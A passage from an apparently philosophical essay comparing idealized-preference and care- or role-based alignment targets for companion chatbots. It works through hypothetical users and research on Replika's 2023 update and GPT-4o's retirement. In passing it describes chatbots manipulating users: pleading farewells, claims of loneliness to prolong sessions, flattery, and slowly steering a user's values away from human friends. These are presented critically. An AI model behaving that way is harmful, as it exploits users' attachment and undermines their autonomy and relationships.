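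Rosati also argues that the adviser is not a coherent person. Someone able to appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of complete obtuseness would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks she shows that such a person is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply only to accounts based on full information. They might not apply to an account based on everything a person is capable of knowing.

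This more modest version suits companion chatbots well. Ruth can learn how many hours she spends talking, what signals the developer trained on and how she tends to feel the next day. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether people would care what their adviser wanted. Cheng and colleagues' participants reacted to their own usage figures in a way that gives slight evidence that people care about such information.

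Another worry is that Brandt's procedure might remove attachments worth keeping. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses Brandt's case of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new job if he weren't appalled by the thought of leaving Harvard, and cognitive psychotherapy might well extinguish that aversion. It isn't obvious that he should therefore go. Loyalty to a place or a person may not survive a long, vivid look at the alternatives, and many people would not want to test it that way.

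The procedure could weaken Ruth's attachment to her chatbot, but it could also weaken her attachment to a dull old friend. Railton's adviser can do better, because Ruth-Plus can see all the friend's faults and might still want Ruth to stay loyal. The adviser version is therefore the better target for companionship.

### Why correct Ruth's wants at all?

David Enoch raised a more basic objection in 2005. If Ruth's desires are what make things good for her, it is unclear why we should replace her actual desires with improved ones. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Enoch suspects that philosophers idealize desires because actual desires give the wrong answers, and that they have no independent reason for the correction. In Ruth's case, the suspicion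 would be that we already think friends are good for her and have designed an adviser who agrees.

Sobel's reply is that accurate information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object. He compares it to testing which ice cream someone likes best. They might cleanse their palate between flavours so that they respond to the ice cream and not to lingering toothpaste, and no one has to know the right flavour beforehand. If Ruth wants to confide in something that cares about her, and the chatbot doesn't care, then she wants the chatbot as she falsely imagines it. He also thinks idealizing would be a strange way to rig an answer, since it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. Enoch responds to him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

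Sobel's reply works well for false beliefs. It does less to justify the other requirement in the definition used here, that the improved person be free of distorting influence. A developer can't tell from information alone whether six months of agreeable conversation has distorted Ruth's taste in company or refined it. Anyone who answers that question is likely to rely on some view of what good company is.

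A developer could instead accept the comparison with the watch and use idealized preferences as evidence of what is good for Ruth. This makes the correction easy to justify. But then something other than her preferences makes the club good for her, and the preferentist has given up the claim that preferences are the fundamental standard. A relational theorist could say that the friendships themselves make the club good for her.

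### How could a developer estimate these preferences?

No chatbot can consult Ruth-Plus, so a developer would have to infer her advice from what the actual Ruth does or says. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how to put abstract standards such as extrapolated volition into practice. The available methods are all indirect, and companionship creates difficulties for each.

The easiest way to estimate someone's idealized preferences is to ask for their goals when they sign up. If Ruth writes that she wants to make friends in her new city, the chatbot has a clear reason not to compete with the club, and it doesn't need to extrapolate far. But people may give answers that sound respectable rather than accurate ones, and many don't expect a relationship to develop. The Character.AI survey suggests that companionship is common even among people who came to the app for something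 else, and a sign-up form would miss most of it.

Delayed ratings would capture some of what Ruth learns later. A developer could ask her whether last month's conversations were a good use of her time. She would take into account her tiredness the next day and the comfort that didn't last, but not the friend she never made, because she doesn't know she would have made one. The chatbot may also have changed the preferences she uses to judge it.

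Ruth could compare life with and without the chatbot by stopping for four weeks and then saying whether she regretted the earlier conversations or missed them. This is a small, practical version of Sobel's adviser, who lives one life after another. But the order of the two periods can affect her judgment. If her friends have stopped inviting her, she will spend the break alone and may conclude that she needs the chatbot when she needs her friends. Her reactions in the first days might also reflect little more than the discomfort of stopping. Railton anticipated the general problem, noting that reflecting on a preference tends to alter it.

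Models of informed choice are meant to calculate what a person would prefer if their factual beliefs were better, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe systems that aim to satisfy those preferences. As the comment on the blog post explains, the AI models how a person decides, separates what they value from what they believe, replaces their beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the decision again.

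Suppose Ruth values an evening with the chatbot at 3. A club evening turns out either well or awkwardly, and she values an awkward one at 0. Using the choice formula from earlier, with β equal to 1, two very different versions of Ruth would behave in the same way:

| | Ruth is too pessimistic about the club | Ruth doesn't much like the club |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a good club evening | 8 | 2.67 |
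| Chance of a good evening, as she sees it | 20% | 60% |
| Actual chance | 60% | 60% |
| Expected value, as she sees it | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| How often she stays in now | 80% | 80% |
| How often she would stay in if informed | 14% | 80% |

If Ruth is too pessimistic, an aligned chatbot should encourage her to go. If she doesn't much like the club, it should leave her alone. Her choices can't show which is true, because she stays in four times out of five in both cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out absurd ones that fit the same behaviour, such as the hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own desires.

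The chatbot could ask Ruth how she expects the evening to go, which would help it tell the two cases apart. It would still have to know the actual chance of a good evening, which depends on people it has never met. If Ruth talks over her worries with the chatbot, it may also have helped make her pessimistic.

These methods fail in different ways, so their results are more credible when they agree. If Ruth signed up to make friends, later thinks she talked too much, and is glad of the time she got back during a break, a developer has decent evidence of what an informed Ruth would want. If the answers conflict, a companion chatbot can follow Yudkowsky's advice that an AI facing too much uncertainty should not guess. It can instead show Ruth the conflict and let her decide. That amounts to seeking her reflective endorsement, which is also the idea behind a test of reliance in Anthropic's constitution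 for its model Claude.

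## What would a care-based or role-based target require of a companion chatbot?

A care-based target would require the developer to notice what Ruth needs, act on it competently and find out from her whether the help worked. A role-based target would require the chatbot to behave as a good friend, carer or assistant would. Neither of these relational targets requires the developer to work out what a better-informed Ruth would want.

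Care-based and role-based targets both cover harms that a developer could easily miss by scoring one session at a time. But neither gives very precise guidance, partly because it is often unclear which role a companion chatbot has.

### Where care ethics comes from

In *In a Different Voice* (1982), the psychologist Carol Gilligan described two ways of reasoning about moral problems, one based on justice and the other on care. The encyclopedia article *Care* recounts how she asked eleven-year-old Jake what to do when responsibility to yourself conflicts with responsibility to others. Jake would give a quarter to the others and keep three quarters for himself. Gilligan saw this as justice reasoning, in which Jake treated the dilemma as an arithmetic problem and responsibility for others as a possible threat to his independence. She argued that psychologists had mostly ignored care reasoning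 because they had left girls and women out of their studies.

Jake might solve Ruth's problem by giving six of her evenings a week to the chatbot and one to the club. Someone reasoning from care would want to know more, such as whether anyone at the club expects her and what she is avoiding when she stays in.

Many readers took Gilligan's work as proof that women have a morality of their own. In *Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care*, the political scientist Joan Tronto argued against tying care to gender. She later extended care theory to politics and institutions.

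Nel Noddings, another early care ethicist, emphasized attention to the particular person. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) draw on her work in *The Code That Binds Us*, writing that caring well requires understanding the situation, the people in it and their specific needs. If a developer instructed a chatbot to encourage every lonely user to join a club, the advice would help some people, but Ruth already belongs to a club and is nervous about going, and a housebound user might find the suggestion insulting.

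Eva Feder Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) argues that theories of justice designed for independent adults neglect people who depend on others and those who look after them. Everyone is dependent as an infant, and most people are again when they are ill or old. Tronto's *Creating Caring Institutions* (2010) goes further, arguing that everyone needs care all the time, including people who seem independent but often pay someone else to clean up after them.

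Care ethicists ask whether the person or institution that someone depends on meets the need well or exploits it. They don't treat dependence as bad in itself. Suppose two men each talk to a companion chatbot for two hours a day and would find it very hard to stop. The first man is housebound. His chatbot encourages him to call his sister, and its developer has promised six months' notice before any major change. Whenever the second man says goodbye, his chatbot tells him it will be lonely, and its developer has just doubled the price. The two men might score the same on a dependence questionnaire, but a care ethicist would object much more strongly to how the second man's developer treats him.

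### Four phases of care

Tronto and Berenice Fisher define care as everything people do to maintain and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), Tronto adds that caring implies action. If someone claimed to care about world hunger but did nothing about it, we would think they had misunderstood the word. By this standard, a chatbot would have to do something for Ruth's friendships beyond telling her it cares about them.

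Tronto divides care into four phases and associates each with a virtue.

| Phase | Virtue | What it might involve for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Attentiveness | Noticing that she has stopped mentioning the club |
| Taking care of | Responsibility | Deciding who has to act on this |
| Care-giving | Competence | Helping her get to the club or find a better one |
| Care-receiving | Responsiveness | Learning whether the help worked and what she thinks of it |

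Attentiveness is difficult for a chatbot whose training rewards one reply at a time, because the important sign is something Ruth has stopped saying. To notice this, the chatbot would need to remember several weeks of conversation, which would reduce her privacy. It would also have to avoid assuming it knows what she needs. Tronto warns that an institution that treats needs as fixed is likely to be mistaken and do harm. A company that sells conversation is tempted to interpret boredom, grief and nerves as needs for more conversation.

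Responsibility belongs mainly to the developer. Tronto observes that the usual labels "care giver" and "care receiver" leave out the people who should notice a need and those who should make sure someone meets it. We then tend to blame whoever does the hands-on work, even if they lack the resources to do it well. Similarly, users see the chatbot and may blame its personality, although a product team chose what to train it for. The developer is responsible for how its product affects Ruth's social life, though not for the whole of that life, which also depends on her and her friends.

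The student trial of a supportive chatbot suggested that competent help is different from a warm reply. On a club night, a competent chatbot might help Ruth think of something to say to the people there, end the conversation in time for her to leave, and ask the next day how it went. If she mentioned suicide, it would help her reach someone qualified. Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers work with relevant experts and not build products for needs they lack the competence to meet.

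Good help also leaves people more able to manage for themselves. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that a good caregiver supports the other person's developing agency instead of aiming for a fixed outcome. Rousse wants designers to move "from catering to caring", and suggests asking whether a system supports or replaces the user's own efforts to express what matters to them. If Ruth wants to apologize to a friend for missing the club, the chatbot could write the message for her, but asking what she wants the friend to know might do her more good.

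Responsiveness depends on how Ruth can make her views known. She can rate the conversations, but Tronto doubts that satisfied customers are evidence of good care. People who need care may lack the information and choices that a market assumes they have. Hospital questionnaires about satisfaction with nursing often go only to the patient, although a relative may have noticed things the patient missed. Someone at the club might notice that Ruth has become withdrawn. A developer could hardly survey her friends without invading her privacy, but it could ask her every month what had changed in her life, including outside the app.

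Ruth also has to be able to disagree with the chatbot about what she needs. Perhaps the people at the club were unkind, and the chatbot's encouragement was a mistake. Tronto sees a warning sign when an institution excludes the people it cares for from judging what they need. She says every caring institution, even a family, needs a place where people can argue about needs. A companion app could let Ruth read and correct what the chatbot has concluded about her, and give her a person at the company to complain to.

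### What a session score leaves out

Even if Ruth rated every session for how well the chatbot had looked after her, the ratings might not show how the relationship was developing. Here are two possible records of the hours she spends talking to it:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising use | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 210 |
| Falling use | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 210 |

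Suppose one user's hours with a companion chatbot fall over time, while another's rise through the same numbers in reverse. An objective that adds up hours gives both records the same score. Yet the first user might be a newcomer who relied on the chatbot until she made friends, and the second might be gradually losing touch with people. The developer can't confirm either explanation from the hours alone. The first user might instead have switched to another app or become too depressed to type, so the developer would need to know something about the rest of her life.

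Ruth's ratings also omit effects on other people. Manzini and colleagues think an AI relationship that benefits the user may still be inappropriate if the user neglects loved ones who materially depend on them. Ruth has no dependants in our example, but someone at the club might have been counting on her for a lift home. Tronto calls carers' tendency to favour those closest to them "parochialism". A chatbot designed to consider only its own user would have this fault.

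The third omission is the company's power. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) calls relationships with AI "layered" because the user has a commercial relationship with the provider behind the personal one with the chatbot. The paper compares this to parents hiring a nanny. Parents who can no longer afford the nanny will try to prepare their child for the change because they care about the child. A company has no such built-in concern for its users and may profit from ending the service.

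Companies can also change a chatbot without shutting it down. After an update in 2023, Replika stopped returning users' sexual advances. In Earp and colleagues' terms, it stopped following norms of mating and kept only those of care. Some users said this had harmed them, and some believed it had harmed their companion too. Ruth might similarly give every conversation top marks until an update replaces the character she knows.

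Manzini and colleagues argue that developers take on duties when people come to rely on a product for something as basic as companionship. At the least, a developer that withdraws the product should take steps to limit the harm. Some users can avoid the developer's control by running an open model on their own computer, but then there may be nobody whose job is to notice when they are in trouble.

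### How researchers have applied these ideas to AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a good assistant as the standard. Such an assistant is uncertain about what the user wants and does not assume that a preference in one context carries over to another. If Ruth enjoys a three-hour conversation on a rainy Sunday, the assistant should not infer that she wants one on a club night. When the options are hard to compare, it helps the user make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best.

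A good assistant lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people. If Ruth is furious with a friend and asks for help writing something cruel, the chatbot might try to talk her out of it. It still has to learn Ruth's preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate this from learning how a good assistant would act on them, so the assistant takes preferences into account rather than treating them as the standard it has to meet.

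Kirk and colleagues start from psychological needs. They use Basic Psychological Needs Theory, which says that people need competence (the experience of mastering something), autonomy (making choices that are authentically their own) and relatedness (a sense of belonging). They connect each need to a dilemma:

- **Competence:** should an AI give users what they want now, or challenge them for the sake of their future selves?
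- **Autonomy:** how can people decide for themselves when the AI is influencing what they prefer?
- **Relatedness:** how should people balance the benefits of AI companionship against their need for human connection?

This explains how the chatbot could be failing Ruth even if she is enjoying herself. It may give her some sense of belonging while leaving her less practised at handling compromise and disagreement in a friendship. Kirk and colleagues also describe a possible cycle in which loneliness strengthens attachment to an AI, which then weakens human relationships further. They suggest that designers could sometimes deliberately add friction so that people don't lose abilities they have stopped using. But they present these as dilemmas and don't say how much weight each need should get. A developer who knows that Ruth needs both autonomy and relatedness still has to decide how hard the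 chatbot should press her to go out.

Manzini and colleagues set a lower bar. They look for minimal requirements that relationships with AI assistants should not violate, and leave people free to decide what kind of relationship they want beyond that. The requirements rest on four values:

- **Benefit:** there is a case against a relationship if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits.
- **Flourishing:** the relationship should leave room for personal growth, though users need not use an AI to improve themselves.
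- **Autonomy:** users should be able to give informed and voluntary consent, which is harder if emotional dependence makes it difficult to leave.
- **Care:** developers should be attentive and responsive to users' needs.

Some of these requirements lead to fairly definite advice. Manzini and colleagues say developers should not design assistants to create emotional dependence, and should explore ways to test for accidental dependence.

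The most ambitious proposal bases AI governance on Tronto's virtues. *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, presents six principles from Caroline Green, the institute's director of research, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Four of them, attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, correspond to Tronto's phases of care. The other two are solidarity, which means making cooperation and care easier and better rewarded across a whole society, and symbiosis, which means building AI that serves a particular community without trying to expand indefinitely.

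In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang describes the first four of six principles as a loop, in which carers learn what to notice next from how people respond to their care. Communities would define what counts as harm and repair, and could appeal when a system got something wrong. Tang also recommends building for "enough", for example with expiry dates and resource limits. A companion app built this way might encourage Ruth to use it less once it had helped her enough. But the six principles are mainly about how communities should govern AI, and don't provide a way to score the chatbot's next reply to Ruth.

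These proposals move away from preferences to different degrees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to replace preferences as the target for general-purpose assistants but still use them as data. Rousse objects to systems that merely serve revealed preferences, but explains the "higher" purposes of care partly in terms of what people want to want, which is close to reflective endorsement. Manzini and colleagues leave open whether assistants should follow users' inferred preferences or some idea of their longer-term interests.

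The other two groups present their work as an addition to existing alignment research. The Institute for Ethics in AI says its framework does not aim to displace existing approaches. Kirk and colleagues say their agenda complements existing research, and they still define alignment in terms of human goals. So a critic who wants to replace preference satisfaction altogether can use both groups' arguments about relationships, but can't claim that either group supports replacing it.

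### Friend, partner or carer?

Role-based norms are most useful when everyone agrees on the role. Earp and colleagues explain how roles differ by distinguishing four functions that a relationship can serve:

- **Care:** giving help because someone needs it, without expecting a particular benefit in return.
- **Transaction:** exchanging benefits and keeping track of who owes what.
- **Hierarchy:** coordinating through one person's authority over another.
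- **Mating:** finding and keeping a sexual or romantic partner.

Each kind of relationship has norms that call for some functions and discourage others. People expect close friends to care for each other without tracking who owes what, and usually without sex. Romantic partners owe each other stronger care, and normally have sex. Parents combine care with authority. In a US sample, these norms predicted people's moral judgements better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

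The same reply can be right in one role and wrong in another. Earp and colleagues imagine a lonely, depressed user who has nobody to talk to. The chatbot says it can't discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor, but it would be a serious failure for a chatbot that screens people for mental health problems.

A companion chatbot could plausibly have any of several roles, and they would lead it to treat Ruth differently:

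| Situation | Friend | Romantic partner | Professional carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth thinks about skipping the club | Encourages her, then accepts her decision | May say it would be nice to spend the evening together | Asks what makes going difficult and helps her plan |
| Ruth flirts | Usually changes the subject | Flirts back | Declines and keeps a professional boundary |
| Ruth returns after a week away | May say they missed her | May say they felt hurt | Asks how she has been, and may see the break as progress |
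| Ruth needs less support | Stays friends | Stays together | Plans how to end the sessions |

A developer who can freely choose a chatbot's role could choose "partner" for commercial reasons, because that role's norms permit more of the behaviour that keeps people talking. Partners ordinarily say "I missed you", for instance, but Manzini and colleagues give the phrase as an example of emotionally expressive design that could worsen users' withdrawal from human relationships.

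General-purpose chatbots have a different problem, because users can change the chatbot's role mid-conversation. Manzini and colleagues describe a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and begins confiding in it for emotional support. An adult might treat one assistant as an adviser, a coach and a confidant in the same week. This will be common, since most people who use AI for companionship use products like ChatGPT.

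Asking people what they expect can help, but it can't settle which norms are right. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 432 US adults about the four functions in seven kinds of relationship to see whether people apply the same norms to AI as to humans. Earp and colleagues say their model describes the norms people have and is not an ethical theory. Many people might expect an AI girlfriend to be jealous, for example, but that would not show a developer should make her jealous.

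Care ethics doesn't require a settled role, but ambiguity is among the standard criticisms of it listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*. In *Values in Good Caring Relations*, Randall (2018) discusses seven values that the philosopher Virginia Held proposed for judging relationships, including attentiveness, empathy and trustworthiness. Randall argues that Held did not sufficiently justify these values and overlooked two others, competence and respect. The resulting nine values can conflict. Remembering that Ruth has stopped mentioning the club is attentive, but she may find it disrespectful if she never agreed to have a chatbot keep track of her friendships.

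### How defenders can answer

Defenders of relational targets can reply that roles differ less than they appear to in the table. A good friend, a good partner and a good carer would all let Ruth leave when she said goodbye, and none would want her to lose all her other friends. These shared limits could apply whichever role the developer chose, much like the minimal requirements that Manzini and colleagues propose. They would rule out the manipulative farewells found in the audit of companion apps, even when a chatbot is playing a boyfriend.

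A chatbot also doesn't have to copy a human role exactly. A human partner who says "stay a little longer" has feelings and a life of their own, and usually isn't acting for a company that profits from the delay. The chatbot's commercial relationship with its user is a good reason to hold it to stricter norms than a human partner, whether or not it can care about anyone. Manzini and colleagues suggest therapists' professional norms as a possible model, because they combine friendliness with emotional distance. A companion character could then be affectionate and even romantic, while its developer accepted some of a professional's duties, such as watching for dependence and preparing users for the relationship to end.

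This would settle many of the clearest cases of exploitation. It helps less with decisions such as whether the chatbot should mention the club once or three times. Pressing too little might leave Ruth isolated, while pressing too much would be paternalistic. Defenders can fairly say that people face the same uncertainty with their friends and can still tell good friends from bad ones. But a friend can see Ruth's face when she answers, and a developer's misjudgment may affect millions of people rather than one.

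Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected should negotiate the standards for each role. Tronto's view of institutions supports this, since she expects people to disagree about needs and thinks they should have a place to do so. For companion chatbots, the participants might include current users, people who have quit, relatives, clinicians and developers. They could probably agree fairly quickly that a chatbot must not plead with someone who wants to leave. It would be harder to agree on whether it may tell Ruth that it missed her, because some users would consider that manipulative and others would say it is what they are paying for.

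## When do the two targets disagree, and which gives the better verdict?

An informed Ruth and a good friend of hers would probably both advise her chatbot's developer to drop the farewell tricks and stop competing with the club. To find out whether the idealized-preference or the relational target is better, we need users for whom the advice might differ, such as the five below.

| User | Idealized-preference target | Relational target |
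|---|---|---|
| Knows all about the chatbot and is happy with the attachment | Support it | Support it, unless people need human friends whatever they think |
| Housebound, with nobody to visit him | Keep the chatbot, and offer visitors if an informed version of him would want them | Keep the chatbot, and have someone try to arrange visitors |
| No longer values friends, because of the chatbot | Depends on which version of her the developer idealizes | Distrust the change because of how it happened |
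| Content, while his daughter goes without his attention | Object only if an informed version of him would mind | Object whether or not he would mind |
| Wants the chatbot to stop urging her to see people | Stop, unless she would want it to persist | Stop, but keep paying attention |

The relational target gives the better verdict when the chatbot has changed what its user values, and when the user's contentment harms someone else. The idealized-preference target gives the better verdict for the well-informed user, because it protects her from other people's ideas of how she should live. For the other two users, a sensible developer would build nearly the same chatbot under either target.

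### A user who knows what she is doing

Nadia talks to people all day at work and has spent most of her evenings for three years with the same chatbot character. She knows how many hours this takes and that the company profits from them, and she doesn't believe the character has feelings. Last spring she gave it up for a month and saw more of her sister, but she went back because she preferred her old evenings.

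Some real users resemble Nadia. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 204 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30. Participants formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had human qualities such as sentience. They also liked things that no friend could offer, such as constant availability and endless tolerance. Garofalo and Vecchione (2025), in *All the Lonely People*, report that their interviewees often began by saying they knew the chatbot wasn't real, then described feeling real relief. So people can form strong attachments to a chatbot without being mistaken about what it is.

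Nadia's chatbot does well under an idealized-preference target. She already knows the relevant facts and has tried the alternative, so her adviser would have almost nothing to correct.

Many relational theorists could agree, since a good friend might ask Nadia whether she was happy and then believe her. But others think people need human relationships whether or not they miss them. Ye (2026), in *Social Snacks*, argues that reciprocity and friction are part of connection, and that a chatbot removes both because nothing its user does affects anyone. An interviewee called Trevor described his AI partner as a "diet girlfriend", and Ye extends the comparison, calling companion chatbots snacks that can comfort people but can't sustain them.

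The comparison suits Trevor, who wanted a human girlfriend and had not found one. It is less convincing for Nadia. Doctors can measure the harm from a poor diet without asking people what they like, so we know it harms even those who enjoy it. A critic of Nadia's evenings would need similar evidence, but the existing trials measured averages over a few weeks, mostly in people who hadn't sought out a companion. Without that evidence, the critic has only a view about what a good life contains, and Nadia may reasonably disagree. A relational theorist can accept this by giving a lot of weight to Nadia's own account of what she needs, but the idealized-preference target reaches the same conclusion more directly.

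Nadia is still exposed to the company, which could alter the character overnight. Users of Replika and ChatGPT have already been through this.

### Does grief show dependence?

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. Replika tightened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning. Characters that had flirted with users for months now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let users who had joined before 1 February restore their old characters.

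De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, counted posts in Reddit communities about Replika. Before the update, users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. In the weeks afterwards, they wrote about 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The share of negative posts did not rise at the same time of year in 2022, or after a different update in June 2023.

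OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, but OpenAI brought it back for paying users within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and the share must have been higher among users who had access to it.

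This time GPT-4o did not return to ChatGPT. Wu (2026) records in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that on 17 February OpenAI also stopped offering developers the version that had matched ChatGPT's, though an older one remained available. OpenAI had said that feedback about GPT-4o helped it improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so anyone who switched to GPT-5.1 when GPT-4o disappeared lost that too within a month.

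Many users described the loss of GPT-4o as a bereavement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and that one woman was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the 2025 protest. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks.

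Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Neither Wu's analysis nor Lai's, which used posts from just 381 accounts, can show how many users grieved, because the posts came from people who chose to protest.

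This grief shows attachment, but it doesn't prove dependence. People also grieve for pets and friends, and we don't usually conclude that those relationships were unhealthy. To tell whether users were dependent, we would need to know how they coped afterwards and whom they turned to.

Most research on this stops too early. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 cases since 2023 in which a platform changed or ended a companion, and analysed Reddit posts around 19 of them. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately, but the researchers followed each community for only 14 days after the change. Except where users had lost access altogether, they included a change only if there was already evidence that it had upset people, so the study can't be used to estimate how often such changes cause distress.

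*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) states its main finding in its title. If the finding is right and holds for people attached to a companion, some of those who grieved may have been better off later. There is also evidence against assuming that everyone forms a habit. De Freitas notes that in a follow-up four weeks after the randomized trial of Replika, the word games given to the control group were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

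Grief doesn't prove that users lost something good either, since people can be distraught at losing something they want but no longer like. Better evidence comes from what they expect to miss. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things. They expected losing Replika to disappoint them about as much as losing their favourite app (both about 75 out of 100), but expected to mourn Replika more. Only a pet scored higher for mourning, at 75 compared with Replika's 64. The researchers recruited in Replika's own communities, so the participants were probably committed users, but they clearly distinguished losing a companion from losing a useful product.

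GPT-4o's replacement may even have been just as kind. Many users called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint and found no loss of empathy. If that is right, some users missed a particular character they had got to know, and an equally empathetic new one could not replace it. One wrote of a character called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

In many cases, grief is probably a sign of both dependence and a real loss. One user in Lai's sample credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression, and called it their everything. If that is accurate, they benefited from the model and relied on it heavily, as someone with poor sight relies on glasses. Taking away a person's glasses to cure their dependence would be cruel. But the comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o flattered its users. Small also notes that several wrongful death lawsuits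 mention the model.

Either target could therefore support retiring GPT-4o, but both count against how OpenAI first did it. An informed user might accept a safer model but would want some warning, and a company that has encouraged people's attachment owes them a decent ending. Do and colleagues found that users were more distressed in several respects when platforms gave them less help with the transition. They also cite an experiment in which a warning reduced feelings of loss, especially among strongly attached people.

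In 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some people used the time. The #keep4o movement complained in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) that OpenAI had not given "plenty of notice". Posts still peaked around the retirement date, so notice doesn't prevent protest, though it may reduce distress.

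### A housebound user with no better option

Walter is 80 and can't leave his flat without help. His wife has died, his son lives abroad, and nobody visits. He talks to a chatbot for four hours a day. When a nurse asks whether he would like a volunteer to visit, he says he doesn't care for visitors any more.

Walter can keep his chatbot under either target. What he told the nurse looks like an adaptive preference, and the two targets may give it different weight.

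Jon Elster introduced that term, and in *Sour Grapes* (1983) he illustrates the idea with the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. The fox neither notices nor controls the change in its preference, and Elster concludes that such preferences are not autonomous. He contrasts this with deliberately training yourself to want what you can have. He thinks the first process usually makes you think less of the option you can't have, while the second usually makes you think more of the one you can. By that test, we should worry more if Walter says that visitors are a nuisance than if he says he has grown fond of the chatbot.

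Martha Nussbaum worries that people can get used to deprivation. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argues that anyone who defends universal norms has to distinguish among the things people actually desire. She judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, and her list of central capabilities includes affiliation with others. On this view, Walter needs a real opportunity for company, which he is free to turn down.

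Serene Khader thinks it is a mistake to respond to adaptive preferences by denying that deprived people are autonomous. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that deprived people are agents making reasonable choices among limited options, and that the trouble with their preferences is that they don't lead to flourishing lives. If Walter's last three volunteers each came twice and then disappeared, the nurse can regard his answer as sensible and still work with him to find someone more reliable.

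Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many of these preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who gives up on becoming an astronaut and gets absorbed in gardening has adapted without being fooled. Bruckner's test is the person's own appraisal of the preference. If Walter can consider how he came to prefer the chatbot and still endorse that preference, he has good reason to keep using it. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* observes that few commentators would disregard adaptive preferences altogether.

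Bruckner's test fits an idealized-preference target well, while Nussbaum and Khader provide reasons for a relational one. The two targets would give different verdicts on Walter if he learned everything about the volunteers and still said no. For Bruckner, his refusal would come close to settling the question. Khader's approach gives the nurse a reason to find out why he refused, and to ask again once she has fixed whatever was wrong.

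An idealizer can adopt most of this, but has to be careful about how to consult Walter's adviser. If the adviser takes Walter's options as fixed, he will tell Walter to make the most of the chatbot. The idealizer should also ask what the adviser would want other people to do for Walter, which might well be to keep offering visits.

*Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) objects to how much attention philosophers give adaptive preferences, and Walter's case suggests why. He has nobody to visit him, and that would be just as bad if he complained about it every day. Many isolated users do complain. Some of Garofalo and Vecchione's participants had not adapted their preferences at all. They would rather have had a close friend or a therapist, but felt they couldn't get either.

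A relational target can fail these users badly if a developer reduces it to "encourage human contact". Shi (2026), in *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI*, notes that safety features often direct people to friends or family, and that users who have nobody available may take this as rejection. Shi also suggests that companions might be unavailable at certain hours so that people look for support elsewhere. That might get Ruth to the club, but it would leave Walter with no one at three in the morning, so the developer has to start from the relationships each person could actually have.

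### A user whose values the chatbot has changed

Suppose Ruth spends a year with a chatbot that sympathizes whenever she complains about the club and changes the subject whenever she speaks well of it. She comes to think friendship is overrated, and she still thinks so after learning how the chatbot works.

Giving Ruth more information now may change nothing, though the Ruth who moved to the city a year ago would be appalled. An idealized-preference target is supposed to exclude distorting influences, so a defender of this target can say that the chatbot distorted her values, but only with an account of what counts as distortion.

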